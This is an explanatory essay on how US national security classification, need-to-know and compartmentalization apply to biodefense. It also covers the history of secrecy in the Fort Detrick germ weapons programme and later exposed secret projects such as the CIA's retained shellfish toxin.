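# Need-to-know and compartmentalization in national security biodefense

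## How clearances, compartments and need-to-know work in biodefense

Biodefense is the work governments do to detect, assess, prevent and respond to biological attacks. In the United States the term usually also covers natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents. Much of the work is ordinary public health, such as disease surveillance, vaccine research and hospital planning. Some of it is secret because it draws on intelligence about foreign weapons programmes or describes weaknesses that an attacker could use. People who do this secret work hold security clearances, read certain reports only in guarded rooms, and may discuss them only with others whose duties require the information.

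Most of the American rules come from presidents rather than Congress. Franklin Roosevelt issued the first presidential order on classification in March 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*. The current rules are in Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). They were still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives office that supervises the system, cited them in *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026). The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) lists an overhaul of the whole system among the board's aims for the year. The changes made in 2026 were mostly procedural. ISOO issued guidance on using AI tools with classified material, and in November the Defense Department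 introduced a new system for managing its growing volume of classified information, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026). In a letter to the president quoted by ClearanceJobs, ISOO's director, Michael Thomas, described a system that had "operated largely unchanged for over seventy years".

### How a fact becomes secret

Under Obama's order, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify it. The government must own or control the information, or someone must have produced it for the government. The subject must fall into one of eight categories, which include weapons of mass destruction, infrastructure vulnerabilities, intelligence sources and methods, and scientific matters relating to national security. Finally, the official must be able to identify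 or describe the damage that disclosure would do.

The classification level depends on the harm that releasing the information could be expected to do to national security: Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". Officials in significant doubt about whether to classify information should leave it unclassified, and those in doubt about the level should choose the lower one. Official inquiries have nonetheless complained for decades that agencies classify too much. Classification normally lasts ten years but can last up to 25, or longer for a few things such as the identity of a human source or the key design concepts of a weapon of mass destruction.

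*Original classification* is the first decision that a fact needs protection. Only the president, the vice president, officials the president names, and subordinates those officials authorise in writing can make it. Nearly everyone else practises *derivative classification*, which means applying an existing decision to a new document. For example, an analyst who summarises three Secret reports marks the summary Secret, lists the reports, and copies the latest of their declassification dates. The analyst needs training every two years but doesn't need original classification authority.

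Derivative classifiers often work from a *classification guide*, a document that tells staff in advance which facts on a subject are classified, at what level and for how long. A guide must include a precise statement of each element to protect, its level, the reason for classifying it, a date or event for declassification, and the name or identifier of the approving official, according to the Department of Energy's (2022) review of its own guides. Guides that cover biodefense include the U.S. Army regulation *Classification of Former Chemical Warfare, Chemical and Biological Defense* (2005) and a 2017 Defense Department guide on whether equipment can survive chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attack. The 2017 guide is available from The Black Vault, an online archive of released government documents.

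The rule on compilations matters more in biology than in most fields. Public facts can be classified as a compilation if together they reveal a connection that meets the test for secrecy and that none of them reveals alone. A government analyst working from journal articles can therefore produce a Secret document.

### Clearance, then need-to-know

A *clearance* is an official finding that a person may be trusted with classified information up to a given level. Before a person can apply, an agency must establish that they will need access. The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. A biologist with foreign students and co-authors has more to declare than most applicants. Investigators check the answers, and for Top Secret they also interview people who know the applicant. An adjudicator then weighs the findings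 and decides whether to grant the clearance.

A clearance alone does not give someone access to classified information. *Access to Classified Information*, the 1995 executive order on clearances, requires both eligibility and need-to-know, and Obama's order adds a signed nondisclosure agreement. *Need-to-know* is a determination that a particular person requires particular classified information to perform or assist in an authorised government function. It depends on the person's task, so rank and expertise don't satisfy it. A virologist with a Top Secret clearance who advises on vaccine purchasing does not have need-to-know for a Secret report on a foreign laboratory unless the purchasing decision depends on it.

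The person holding the information usually decides who needs to know it, and the incentives favour withholding it. Obama's executive order on classified information provides for sanctions, up to dismissal and loss of access, against people who disclose secrets to the wrong recipient or classify information improperly. It does not list withholding a report from a cleared colleague who needs it as an offence. Agency heads have a general duty to set procedures that make classified information available "to the maximum extent possible" to everyone who qualifies, but the scientist deciding whether to forward a report bears the personal risk of sending it to the wrong person.

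The nondisclosure agreement still binds people after they leave the job. Those who have had access to compartmented intelligence must also submit later writing on related subjects for *prepublication review*, in which officials check the text for secrets before a publisher or journal sees it. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld such a duty against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without submitting it. The court gave the government his profits, although the government had not argued that the book contained classified information. Obama's order lets people with access challenge a classification they think is wrong, before an impartial reviewer and without retribution, but this procedure doesn't cover documents that must go through prepublication review under a nondisclosure agreement.

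### Compartments

When officials think that requiring a clearance and a need to know isn't strict enough for some information, they put it in a *compartment*, a closed subset with its own access list. A person with the right clearance and a plausible need still can't read it until someone adds their name to the list.

Compartments come in two main forms. A *special access programme* protects a particular project or capability. An official creating one must normally find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the usual rules for its classification level would not protect it. The list of people with access must stay reasonably small, and the agency must review the programme every year. *Sensitive compartmented information* covers intelligence, especially *sources and methods*, the people and techniques that produce it. Agencies often guard these more strictly than the finding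 itself. For example, a report might state at the Secret level that a country has resumed work on an agent, but omit the compartmented fact that the claim rests on one defector, so a biologist reading that version could not see the evidence for the conclusion.

Compartments narrow oversight too. For an extraordinarily sensitive special access programme, an agency head may admit ISOO's director and nobody else from that office.

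An agency that receives a classified document may generally pass it to another agency without the originating agency's consent, provided the new readers meet the three tests. The originating agency can prevent this by marking the document as needing its prior consent. Documents created before the 2009 order took effect need that consent even without the marking.

### Which agencies hold what

Before the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, the main civilian agencies for disease, farming and the environment could handle other agencies' secrets but could not create their own, as an older Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule states. On 10 December 2001, President George W. Bush gave the secretary of health and human services the power to classify information up to Secret, in the White House's *Designation Under Executive Order 12958* (2001). He gave the same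 power to the EPA's administrator in an order of 6 May 2002 and to the secretary of agriculture in another of 26 September 2002. A health department spokesman expected the department to use the power on a "narrow subset" of documents, according to California Healthline's *HHS Secretary Given Power to Classify Information*, and officials gave vaccine storage sites as one example.

Obama renewed all three powers in his list of classifying officials, *Original Classification Authority* (Federal Register, 2010), and barred the Secretary of Agriculture and the EPA administrator from delegating theirs. The table lists these powers alongside what each agency typically holds.

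| Agency | Typical secret holdings in biodefense | Highest level it may originally classify | May create a special access programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Threats to troops, gaps in protective equipment and medical defences | Top Secret | Yes |
| Intelligence agencies, under the Director of National Intelligence | Reports on foreign programmes, with their sources and methods | Top Secret | Yes |
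| Homeland Security | National risk assessments, forensic work on biological agents | Top Secret | Yes |
| Justice, including the FBI | Investigations of suspected attacks and plots | Top Secret | Yes |
| Energy | Detection and modelling work at the national laboratories | Top Secret | Yes |
| State | Diplomatic reporting, judgments on treaty compliance | Top Secret | Yes |
| Health and Human Services | Stockpile details, gaps in preparedness, assessments of attacks on food | Secret | No |
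| Agriculture | Weak points in crops, livestock and high-security laboratories | Secret, by the secretary alone | No |
| EPA | Weak points in water systems and decontamination | Secret, by the administrator alone | No |

The departments with the most biologists and physicians can't classify anything as Top Secret, and they can't create special access programmes without the president's permission. They depend on the security agencies to admit them to existing ones.

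HHS (the health department), the EPA and the Department of Agriculture have also made little use of their own power to classify information. HHS (2012) counted about 30 documents that it had originally classified since December 2001. It had one classification guide, for Food and Drug Administration studies of how terrorists might attack the food supply, and one expert who used it. The National Coalition for History notes that the EPA wrote its first guide during a review set in motion by Obama's order, which was more than seven years after the agency gained the power to classify. Allen (2022) reported in *FY 2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review (FCGR)* that the Department of Agriculture had a single guide with eight topics, but it also had access to two classified networks run by other agencies. The low counts cover only the secrets a department creates, and its staff may read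 many more that come from elsewhere.

### Why biology is not secret from birth

Under the Atomic Energy Act, information on designing nuclear weapons or producing special nuclear material is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out without government money. Lawyers call such information "born classified". No statute treats biological information this way. A dangerous biological finding becomes secret only when an official, or a contractor following a guide, decides that it meets the conditions in Obama's order. The order excludes basic research "not clearly related to the national security".

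Classification and export controls took hold mainly in mathematics, engineering and the physical sciences, as the Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* described in 2006, while biologists handled the risks of genetic engineering largely through self-regulation. Most biological knowledge comes from universities, hospitals and companies whose staff have no clearances. On the nuclear side, the Energy Department reported 128 classification guides in its review, 88 of which contained 3,374 topics under the presidential order, not counting anything secret under the Atomic Energy Act. The contrast with agriculture's eight topics exaggerates the gap, because the Energy Department covers far more than weapons physics and much of biodefense falls under Defense Department guides, but the gap is still very large.

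The main protection for open biology is National Security Decision Directive 189, which Ronald Reagan issued in 1985. It made it federal policy that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to proprietary research or industrial development. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research at a university or laboratory, the directive makes classification the means of control. The funding agency should decide whether to classify the work before it awards a grant, and review its grants periodically afterwards. It may not restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified fundamental research unless a statute allows it.

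The directive fits what scientists expect. In biology, a result counts once a journal has published it in enough detail for other laboratories to repeat the work, and careers depend on such papers. Scientists accept some limits on this norm. Editors of major life science journals agreed in a joint statement that a few papers should appear only in modified form or not at all (quoted in the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences*, 2017).

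The directive leaves open whether classification suits biology. The Congressional Research Service doubted that classification would work in fields with no history of it, or that biologists would accept it. On paper, an agency worried about a university finding can either classify it or leave it unrestricted.

### Controlled unclassified information

Between the two is *controlled unclassified information*, which is not classified but which a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. A laboratory's security plan is a typical example. ISOO's *Unpacking "It's Classified" One Secret at a Time* notes that the programme rests on a separate executive order, number 13556. The programme replaced a jumble of agency labels such as "sensitive but unclassified". Readers need a lawful government purpose but no clearance. Since 2026, ISOO has issued its guidance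 on classified and controlled unclassified information in a single series because it regards both as having national security implications.

Some information on a subject can be public while the rest is controlled. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, reproduces a table that shows this for a class of chemical agents. General characteristics, such as names and relative toxicity, are eligible for public release, while the government's own toxicity reports are controlled. The two categories differ in the amount of detail and in who paid for the data.

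The grey zone is awkward for academics because the Reagan directive was meant to rule out restrictions short of classification on fundamental research. A scientist who agrees to let an agency vet a paper may also lose the right to discuss the work freely with foreign colleagues, because export controls exempt fundamental research only if it is free of government prepublication review.

### A contractor has an idea

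*Anonymous answers*, a collection of interviews with unnamed biosecurity specialists by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, includes a deliberately absurd example of how the rules apply, given by an expert who works in government. Someone on a government contract works out a way to commit mass murder with a paperclip. The contract's classification guide treats new vulnerabilities involving paperclips as Secret, so the idea is Secret as soon as the contractor thinks of it. The example is hypothetical and comes from one anonymous person, but each step matches the text of the order.

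A contractor has no power of original classification, but doesn't need it to mark an idea that a classification guide lists as Secret, because the official who approved the guide already made that decision. The contractor writes the idea down on an approved system, marks it Secret, and cites the guide. If no guide covers the idea, a contractor who believes it needs classification must still protect it and promptly send it to the agency with the relevant expertise and authority, which has 30 days to decide. If that agency is the Department of Agriculture, the secretary must make the decision personally.

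The government official who supervises the contract may be told about the idea. So may a teammate with a Secret clearance whose work on the project requires it, but not a colleague who has the same clearance and works on a different contract. A cleared official at the health department may also be told if their job includes planning a response, unless the originating agency has marked the document as requiring its consent for further sharing. If the idea goes into a special access programme, none of these people may be told about it until someone adds them to the access list.

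The paperclip manufacturer, who could perhaps change the product, has no access to the information. Neither does a university scientist who might see a fix, or a state health officer without a clearance. An agency head can authorise emergency disclosure to such people when there is an imminent threat to life or the defence of the homeland requires it, but a theoretical weakness will rarely qualify. The Food and Drug Administration has handled a version of this problem by classifying its assessments of attacks on food as Secret while using the results to advise the food industry on improvements. Another expert in the 80,000 Hours collection described a less satisfactory arrangement, in which companies that make DNA to order must judge whether a customer's sequence is dangerous, but the government gives them only some of the sequences it is worried about.

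A contractor who thinks the marking is unjustified can challenge it. The final appeal goes to an interagency panel, which had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026. Most were probably requests from the public for old documents. ISOO reported that more than half had reached the panel because an agency missed its own deadline. Few people seem to challenge markings. Allen recorded no challenges at the Department of Agriculture between the department's 2017 and 2022 reviews.

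Finally, suppose a biologist with no government contract or grant has the same idea a week later. The government doesn't own or control the idea, and nobody produced it for the government, so Obama's order doesn't apply and she may publish. Even if she does, the contractor's version stays Secret until an official declassifies it. She may well prefer to warn the government quietly. The expert with the paperclip thought this was the real gap, since academics struggle to handle such findings and need a safe way to pass them to someone who can act.

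## What the archives show about secrecy in the US germ weapons programme

The United States ran a secret programme to develop biological weapons from the Second World War until November 1969, when President Richard Nixon ended offensive work. Its centre was Camp Detrick (later Fort Detrick), an airfield outside Frederick, Maryland, which had thousands of staff by 1945. Few of the microbiologists who went there had any experience of security clearances or classification. In *The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War*, Vogel (2021) used letters, committee minutes and the files of scientific societies to reconstruct how they responded to secrecy. He found that they opposed it when it stopped them publishing, but supported it when it kept critics and legislators away from their science.

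### Wartime habits

US officials called for secrecy before the country had any germ weapons. In early 1942 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences advised the Secretary of War that germ warfare was feasible. That April the Secretary wrote to President Roosevelt that the subject was "dirty business" and needed "great secrecy", according to Merck, in *A Report to the Secretary of War*. George Merck, a pharmaceutical executive, ran the War Research Service, the civilian agency that first directed the work. From the start, officials wanted to manage public opinion as well as keep information from the enemy. The Secretary liked the idea of a civilian agency partly because it would help keep the public from worrying that the War Department planned to use germs offensively.

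Recruits came mostly through personal acquaintance. Ira Baldwin, a University of Wisconsin bacteriologist who became Detrick's first scientific director, knew that his mentor E. B. Fred kept travelling to Washington but didn't learn why until a meeting in December 1942. People who received clearances read and signed a copy of the Espionage Act. Vogel thinks the organisers usually knew a candidate's politics and willingness to do weapons work before they put his name forward, so the formal vetting came second. The FBI held up Roger Adams, a conservative chemist, for several months during vetting because it confused him with another Professor Adams who supposedly had communist sympathies.

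Inside the programme, scientists had to share more than they were used to. Bacteriologists normally worked in small groups and kept unfinished results from rivals until they could publish, but the War Research Service wanted regular reports. I. Forest Huddleson of Michigan State, who had developed a human vaccine against brucellosis, reported on it and sent doses on request, but left out the details others needed to make it. When the Army moved his project to a Detrick team under a rival in 1944, he hinted that he would withhold the vaccine unless he got sole credit after the war. He eventually sent doses, but the Army still did not know his method in 1947, even though the Detrick team had the clearances and the need to know.

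In late 1944 Detrick's plant scientists heard that researchers working for the Department of Agriculture had independently repeated some of their work on herbicides and were about to publish. They couldn't warn the other group off, because it was secret that Detrick studied herbicides at all. The programme's advisers used a voluntary wartime arrangement with journal editors to hold the paper back. That suited the scientists, who wanted the credit, and the Army, which was considering herbicides as a weapon against crops.

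The advisers then looked for a way to protect researchers' claims to have made discoveries first. They considered having journal editors accept papers during the war, record the date, and print them afterwards, but the editors had no need to know, so the plan was not adopted. They also considered having the Academy store and date the papers itself. That plan failed too, because the few cleared scientists who could have judged the papers were already overworked.

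### What Detrick published

When the war ended, many of the scientists expected to publish freely. Instead, every document written at Detrick stayed secret until a reviewer with the right clearance and enough expertise had read and released it. Few people qualified, so papers had to wait. The guidelines were liberal for a while, and in 1946 and 1947 Detrick's scientists published 146 papers and one book.

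Vogel compared the number of pages they published in those two years with the number in their "special reports", the internal documents that summed up a project or topic. The table shows some of his subjects and the total for all of them.

| Subject | Pages in internal reports | Pages published | Published pages as a share of internal pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | 34 | 69 | 203% |
| Airborne microbes | 209 | 246 | 118% |
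| Herbicides | 404 | 199 | 49% |
| Anthrax | 845 | 166 | 20% |
| Plant diseases | 537 | 61 | 11% |
| Laboratory safety | 776 | 46 | 6% |
| Munitions | 276 | 0 | 0% |
| Production | 173 | 0 | 0% |
| All subjects | 5,132 | 1,314 | 26% |

The zeros for munitions and production are unsurprising, but the other figures are harder to read as policy. The idea of a germ weapon depended on whether airborne microbes could reliably infect people, yet more pages on that subject were published than appeared in the secret reports. The reason is the one book, by the microbiologist Theodor Rosebury, who had directed the research and spent the spring of 1946 preparing his reports for the reviewers. He later said that more would have been published if his colleagues had moved as fast. Laboratory safety looks like the most tightly held subject apart from weapons and production, which Vogel suspects is only because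 the safety staff had written an unusual number of internal pages. The percentages therefore partly measure how quickly and how much the researchers wrote. They also compare typescript pages with printed ones, and a published page need not correspond to any particular secret page.

In 1944 the Army classified nearly all information on biological warfare as Top Secret, but it let people ignore the most burdensome handling rules while the war lasted. Officials tightened the rules in late 1947, as they came to see the programme as a political embarrassment, and people now had to follow the handling rules too. Detrick published fewer than half as many papers over the next two years. Baldwin recalled that even the letters "BW", for biological warfare, were Top Secret, and that officials had classified some documents after releasing them to the public.

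Baldwin by then chaired a Pentagon advisory group on the subject, called Committee X to conceal its purpose. The committee argued for looser secrecy rules on practical grounds. It estimated in 1947 that an effective programme needed 500 to 600 technically trained people. Detrick had a research budget of about $2.2 million a year and had to compete for staff with expanding universities and public health laboratories. Few good microbiologists would come if they could not publish. The Pentagon adopted the committee's policy, and from the Korean War onwards Detrick usually published 55 to 80 papers a year.

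The benefit of publishing was spread unevenly. Between 1946 and 1971 Detrick's scientists published 1,632 papers under 1,202 names, but nearly half of those authors appeared on only one paper, and just 21 people had their names on more than half the papers. Some subjects also stayed secret, and little appeared on airborne infection between 1947 and the early 1960s. Detrick's supporters then decided that too many of their colleagues doubted germ weapons would work, and organised open conferences to persuade them.

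A survey that Detrick commissioned in the mid-1960s found that many of its staff cared about publishing in journals. Of the 138 people who answered, 82 had published at least one journal article in the previous five years, and 77 had written internal reports. Some of the articles were probably written elsewhere, because 63 of the 138 had joined Detrick during those five years. In 1964 Detrick published 60 papers, a little under one for every ten of its research scientists. The survey report called the extent of staff interest in journals "unfortunate". It pointed out that security rules did not stop anyone writing government reports, and that a good report could reach more readers than some journals did.

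Physicists had accepted something like that bargain. According to the historian Peter Westwick, those in the nuclear weapons laboratories recreated their professional life in secret, with classified journals and conferences. Most of Detrick's biologists didn't want to do the same. Whole fields of physics were classified, so a physicist could make a reputation among cleared colleagues. Most microbiologists worked in the open and couldn't read Detrick's secret research, so it did little for a biologist's reputation.

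Nobody outside government can say what share of Detrick's work these papers represent. The journalist Seymour Hersh claimed in 1968, without giving a direct source, that only about 15 per cent of papers got clearance. There is no complete public list of the internal reports written after the war. Roughly three-quarters of the programme's 6,150 or so laboratory notebooks survive, but the public cannot read them even though they are unclassified. The programme's former leaders commissioned the list of open papers in the 1970s, and they liked to cite Detrick's publications as proof that it had been a good scientific citizen. That is no reason to doubt the count, but they made no similar effort to list what stayed secret.

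### Advisers and their safes

Much of the programme's business passed through university professors who held clearances and advised part-time. To them, a document's classification mattered mainly because it determined how they could store and move it. They could send Confidential papers by registered mail. Secret papers needed two envelopes and a log of who held them. A messenger or the adviser himself had to carry anything Top Secret. Some advisers travelled to Washington a day early to read their papers there, which probably left them little time to think about what they had read.

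People found ways around this. Perry Wilson, a Wisconsin microbiologist running the science at the Army's Utah test site, needed to tell Baldwin which immunisations to get before a visit. He identified the microbes by naming the scientists who had worked on them, so the letter contained no classified word. Officials also chose classification levels according to who they wanted to read a document. One Pentagon committee wanted more people in government to read a 1949 report on the effectiveness of biological warfare, so it marked the report Secret even though the contents fitted the definition of Top Secret. The choice was sensible, but it makes a marking poor evidence of how dangerous its author thought the contents were.

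Because of secrecy, historians can follow the advisers' quarrels over budgets and staff much better than their technical judgments. Baldwin scrupulously removed classified papers from his files, and the letters he and his friends kept are often vague on the points that mattered most.

Some scientists disliked the secrecy. Paul Hudson of Ohio, who had worked at Detrick during the war, told Baldwin in the late 1940s that he did not like secrecy in science or in his own life. He also admitted that he had nowhere to keep classified papers. Baldwin offered to have a messenger deliver and collect them, and Hudson joined. The rules later became stricter. By 1961 a receptionist without a clearance could not accept Secret mail, and in 1967 an inspector ruled that the safe in which Baldwin had kept Top Secret papers for two decades was not good enough even for Secret ones. Vogel argues that this growing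 burden isolated Detrick when it most needed outside support.

In return, advisers got influence. In the summer of 1952, many of Detrick's senior scientists were thinking of resigning over how the Army Chemical Corps managed them. Baldwin warned the Army's chief scientist and urged him to give the laboratory more autonomy. He also listened to the scientists' complaints and helped those who left find academic jobs. One Chemical Corps colonel objected that advisers let themselves become "sounding boards" for junior staff with "axes to grind". Despite the need-to-know rule, a good deal of information at Detrick passed between old colleagues who trusted each other and happened to hold clearances.

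### An open secret

The public learned of the programme in early 1946 from an official report by Merck that ran to a few pages, whereas the government's account of the atomic bomb, published the year before, had filled a book. Officials then said almost nothing more about biological weapons, so Americans knew the programme existed but could not discuss it in any detail. In the public debate over whether to build the hydrogen bomb, some participants knew roughly how powerful it might be, but opponents of germ weapons had no comparable facts to use.

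The silence also suited many of the scientists. Baldwin thought loud publicity about the atomic bomb had brought physicists their oppressive security rules, and he did not want Congress to impose similar rules on microbiology. Partly for that reason, he lobbied for scientists' right to publish technical papers while discouraging "sensational" public discussion of the work's purpose. The letters show that he and his friends feared a law like the Atomic Energy Act. But nobody knows whether Congress would otherwise have made biological findings secret from the moment of discovery, so the letters cannot show that keeping quiet prevented it.

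Rosebury co-wrote an influential 1942 study of which diseases might serve as weapons and worked at Detrick for the rest of the war, but afterwards he turned against the programme. When he and the immunologist Elvin Kabat published a long review of germ weapons in 1947, a Harvard bacteriologist who had done research for Detrick campaigned for Columbia University to dismiss them both. For his popular book *Peace or Pestilence* (1949), Rosebury had to be able to show that each fact came from an open source and not from his memory of Detrick.

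He described the difficulty in a letter that year. He could mention unpublished university research that he knew of, and perhaps prompt someone to repeat it. But he could not mention secret research unless he also knew that it had appeared in print, even when he saw no conceivable reason for the secrecy. The people best placed to criticise the programme therefore had to be the most careful. Outsiders with the same suspicions could say whatever they liked, but officials could dismiss them as ignorant.

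Secrecy affected who would speak about biological warfare. In 1947 the geneticist Salvador Luria and some colleagues drafted a resolution for the Society of American Bacteriologists, warning of its dangers. Rosebury declined to sign because he could not discuss the matter as freely as he might wish. He suggested they find someone with no official connection, and they did. But the society's president sent the resolution to a committee that included two men who had done wartime research for Detrick, and nobody heard of it again. That summer an international congress of microbiologists in Copenhagen, where people friendly to Detrick did not control the agenda, condemned biological warfare by acclamation.

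Some supporters of the programme wanted less secrecy. Walter Nungester, a Michigan microbiologist and former Detrick researcher, became the society's president in 1951 and wanted to tell thousands of doctors and bacteriologists about the military's field trials, either by declassifying the results or by giving the readers security clearance. A committee he appointed urged the government to give public health laboratories any secret methods it had for detecting germs quickly, because an hour's delay after an attack might make some protective measures useless. Baldwin saw no reason to give useful information to potential enemies. Nungester answered that the Russians could already have worked out the outline, and that only American civilians remained uninformed. He had a good point about the health workers, although he also hoped that better-informed doctors would support a bigger offensive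 programme.

The argument stopped in February 1952, when North Korea and China accused the United States of using germ weapons in Korea. The United States denied it, and Vogel thinks the American programme was almost certainly incapable of the attacks described. But officials became far more guarded about any detail that might seem to support the charge. They falsely denied that the United States had ever researched disease-carrying insects, a minor part of the programme, and made that research one of its most closely held secrets. Vogel thinks they were trying to avoid embarrassment. Stephen Endicott and Edward Hagerman, the historians whose archival work Vogel relies on for this episode, think officials were hiding something worse.

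Fear also helped keep scientists quiet. When a researcher at a drug company suggested in 1952 that the bacteriologists' society consider a resolution against biological warfare, its secretary replied that this would be hypocritical, given how many members had worked at Detrick. The researcher backed down and wrote that he was "not anxious to become a martyr". At Berkeley, the microbiologist Michael Doudoroff lost his federal research money after he criticised a Navy biological laboratory linked to the university and a colleague reported him to the FBI. Since people in his position had reason not to put their views in writing, the archives probably understate how much dissent there was.

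### The microbiologists' advisory committee

In 1955 the society's president, H. Orin Halvorson, who also advised the Chemical Corps, set up a standing committee to advise Detrick. Its members met the scientists there for about two days a year, toured the laboratories and told the scientific director what they thought of the work. Members needed security clearances, so a president of the society without one could appoint people to a committee whose work he was not allowed to know about.

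The society, which became the American Society for Microbiology in 1961, listed the committee openly alongside its others, but many members in northern California first heard of it in January 1967, from articles in the journal *Science* by the reporter Elinor Langer. Alvin Clark, the Berkeley biologist who led the branch, tried to arrange a discussion, but some people he approached refused because they feared breaking security rules. He also invited Riley Housewright, Detrick's scientific director and the society's president the year before. Housewright replied that the lecture fund was for purely scientific subjects. Privately, he told a colleague that he saw no point in sending a "sacrificial goat" to face people whose questions showed that they had already made up their minds. At the national meeting that May, a group from New York moved to abolish the committee and lost heavily. One of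 Detrick's defenders remembered the vote as about ten to one.

Clark's branch finally held its debate on 11 November 1967. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist who had dealt amicably with Detrick's scientists for years, objected to how the committee got its members. He said they were people who already had some interest in biological warfare and whom officials regarded as "safe and clearable", and that the military was deluding itself if it thought the society had picked the best experts. An officer of the society put the names forward, on a matter about which ordinary members could know very little. If the Army wanted prominent microbiologists, he said, it could find the society's officers on a public list and approach them directly. He was calling for the government to publicise the research, not to stop it, partly because he thought wider knowledge would lead to more work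 on controlling infectious disease.

The committee's membership partly supports his claim. Its first members included one of Detrick's wartime scientists and another who had left only in 1952, and later members included a geneticist who had worked there for almost ten years. But the committee also recruited some people with no apparent earlier tie to Detrick, such as Karl Habel of the National Institutes of Health, so the clearance rule did not by itself confine the choice to insiders. The rule did exclude anyone who could not get a clearance or didn't want one, which would have included many of the programme's critics.

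Other members at the debate asked whether a committee with secret business belonged in an open scientific society with some foreign members, and whether having one amounted to endorsing germ weapons. Its defenders answered that the committee gave the society its best chance of influencing policy. The branch voted to ask the national society to disband the committee, but acknowledged that Detrick's research might be useful to public health.

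Two weeks later the committee voted unanimously to abolish itself, though for mixed reasons. James Moulder, its chairman, did not think the society should keep a standing committee for any government agency. Others thought two days a year was too little to be useful and would have preferred a stronger committee. In its formal report in March 1968, the committee gave the best argument against abolition. It argued that security restrictions tended to cut Detrick's laboratories off from the rest of science, so they needed some other form of regular contact with leading microbiologists.

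The society's council accepted the recommendation in May 1968. The new president, Luria, had helped to draft the failed resolution of 1947. He announced the decision at the annual banquet as an ethical stand against secret military research, and nobody applauded. Members who had agreed to drop the committee on practical grounds took his speech as an attack on their colleagues, and the next day's business meeting voted by 172 to 58 to restore the committee. Luria apologised, said that he had spoken only for himself, and put the question to the council again by postal ballot. This time both sides argued only about the interests of the profession. The council confirmed the abolition that summer, and the society told Housewright in October. Most of the members who voted at the business meeting had wanted to keep the tie to Detrick, so the abolition is weak evidence that the profession had turned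 against secret work.

By 1969 the long silence about germ weapons was hurting those who had kept it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist outside the society, had become a leading public critic of the weapons. The society's leaders considered germ weapons their subject and worried that chemists and geneticists would speak for the country on it, but few of them had practice discussing it publicly. Nixon's announcement that November came after an internal review had concluded that the weapons brought political trouble for little military gain.

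### The view from Porton Down

Britain's programme was at Porton Down in Wiltshire and shared information with the Americans and Canadians throughout this period. The historical sociologist Brian Balmer studied it through minutes and policy papers, and Vogel uses his work as a comparison. Balmer argues that secrecy changed the science. For instance, Porton's scientists gave unusual weight to accidents because they could not repeat them without harming people or exposing the programme.

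According to Balmer, Porton's scientists also used their own uncertainty to argue for more research. They stressed how unsure they were about what germ weapons could do, then described the worst that their Soviet counterparts might be doing in secret. Scientists who advise on policy in public, by contrast, normally gain authority by being sure of the facts.

The American programme began with a similar argument. The Academy's committee told the Secretary of War in 1942 that only experience could show the value of germ weapons, and that it was wise to assume a nation at war would use any method that seemed to offer an advantage. Merck admitted that the evidence about other countries' research between the wars was largely rumour, but wrote that by 1941 there was enough of it to worry responsible officials. Such reasoning is hard to challenge from outside, because a lack of evidence about the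 enemy counts as a reason to carry on. But it is not always wrong. Japan's army had been running a large secret programme in occupied Manchuria since 1937.

The American and British classification systems did not always match. When the United States abolished its lowest classification level, Restricted, in the 1950s, American offices began to treat British Restricted papers as Confidential, so fewer Americans could read the same papers.

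### What later biodefense inherited

The rules Baldwin knew clearly survive in much of Obama's order, though the release dates that documents now normally carry may be a later addition. Vogel dates the basic structure of today's secrecy system to the 1940s and its present form to the early 1950s.

Vogel can trace the programme's influence best in laboratory safety. Detrick set up a safety division in 1943, partly because an escaped germ could have revealed the programme. The division developed sealed cabinets and strict working procedures, and its director, Arnold Wedum, built a network of safety specialists who brought them into civilian laboratories by the 1970s. The archives document the people, equipment and meetings through which these practices spread beyond the secret programme.

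The link is much weaker for attitudes to sharing. The people who might have passed Detrick's caution on to present-day biodefense officials largely dispersed. Detrick lost hundreds of employees after 1969, and much of the site went to cancer research in 1972. Half of the presidents of the microbiologists' society between 1930 and 1970 had some connection with biological weapons research during their careers, but only three later presidents did. The society did not officially take up the subject again until the 1990s, when it treated biological weapons as a threat to guard against. Some habits may have passed through the military and intelligence agencies, whose records are harder to see. But officials who work under similar rules, and risk similar penalties for telling the wrong person, could easily have become just as cautious without Detrick's influence.

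## What exposed programmes show about secret biological work after 1969

When President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, he confined American work on them to defence. Researchers could still study "those offensive aspects" of biological agents that they needed to understand to plan defences, and the intelligence agencies were to keep watching other countries' programmes. Medical research on vaccines and treatments then went to the Army's medical institute at Fort Detrick, which published much of its work. Research on American weak points, and on what an enemy's weapon might look like, mostly stayed secret.

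Outsiders know about secret biological work after 1969 largely from projects that became public against the wishes of the people running them. These cases are good evidence of how secrecy can go wrong but almost no evidence of how often it does, because Senate hearings are unlikely to cover secret projects whose staff followed orders and harmed nobody, or breaches that nobody reported.

### The toxin in the storeroom

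In September 1975, Frank Church's Senate committee investigating the intelligence agencies opened its public hearings with the case of 11 grams of shellfish toxin, which the CIA had kept in a storeroom for five years after Nixon ordered such stocks destroyed. One CIA official estimated that it was enough to kill thousands of people. The hearing transcript, the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976), is unusually detailed because the senators questioned both the CIA's former director and the branch chief who had accepted the toxin.

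The project began in May 1952, when the CIA arranged for the Special Operations Division at Detrick to do research for it and hold a stock of agents. William Colby, who ran the agency when the toxin came to light, said in *Statement by W. E. Colby Director of Central Intelligence* (1975) that only two or three CIA officers had access at any one time and that they wrote little down.

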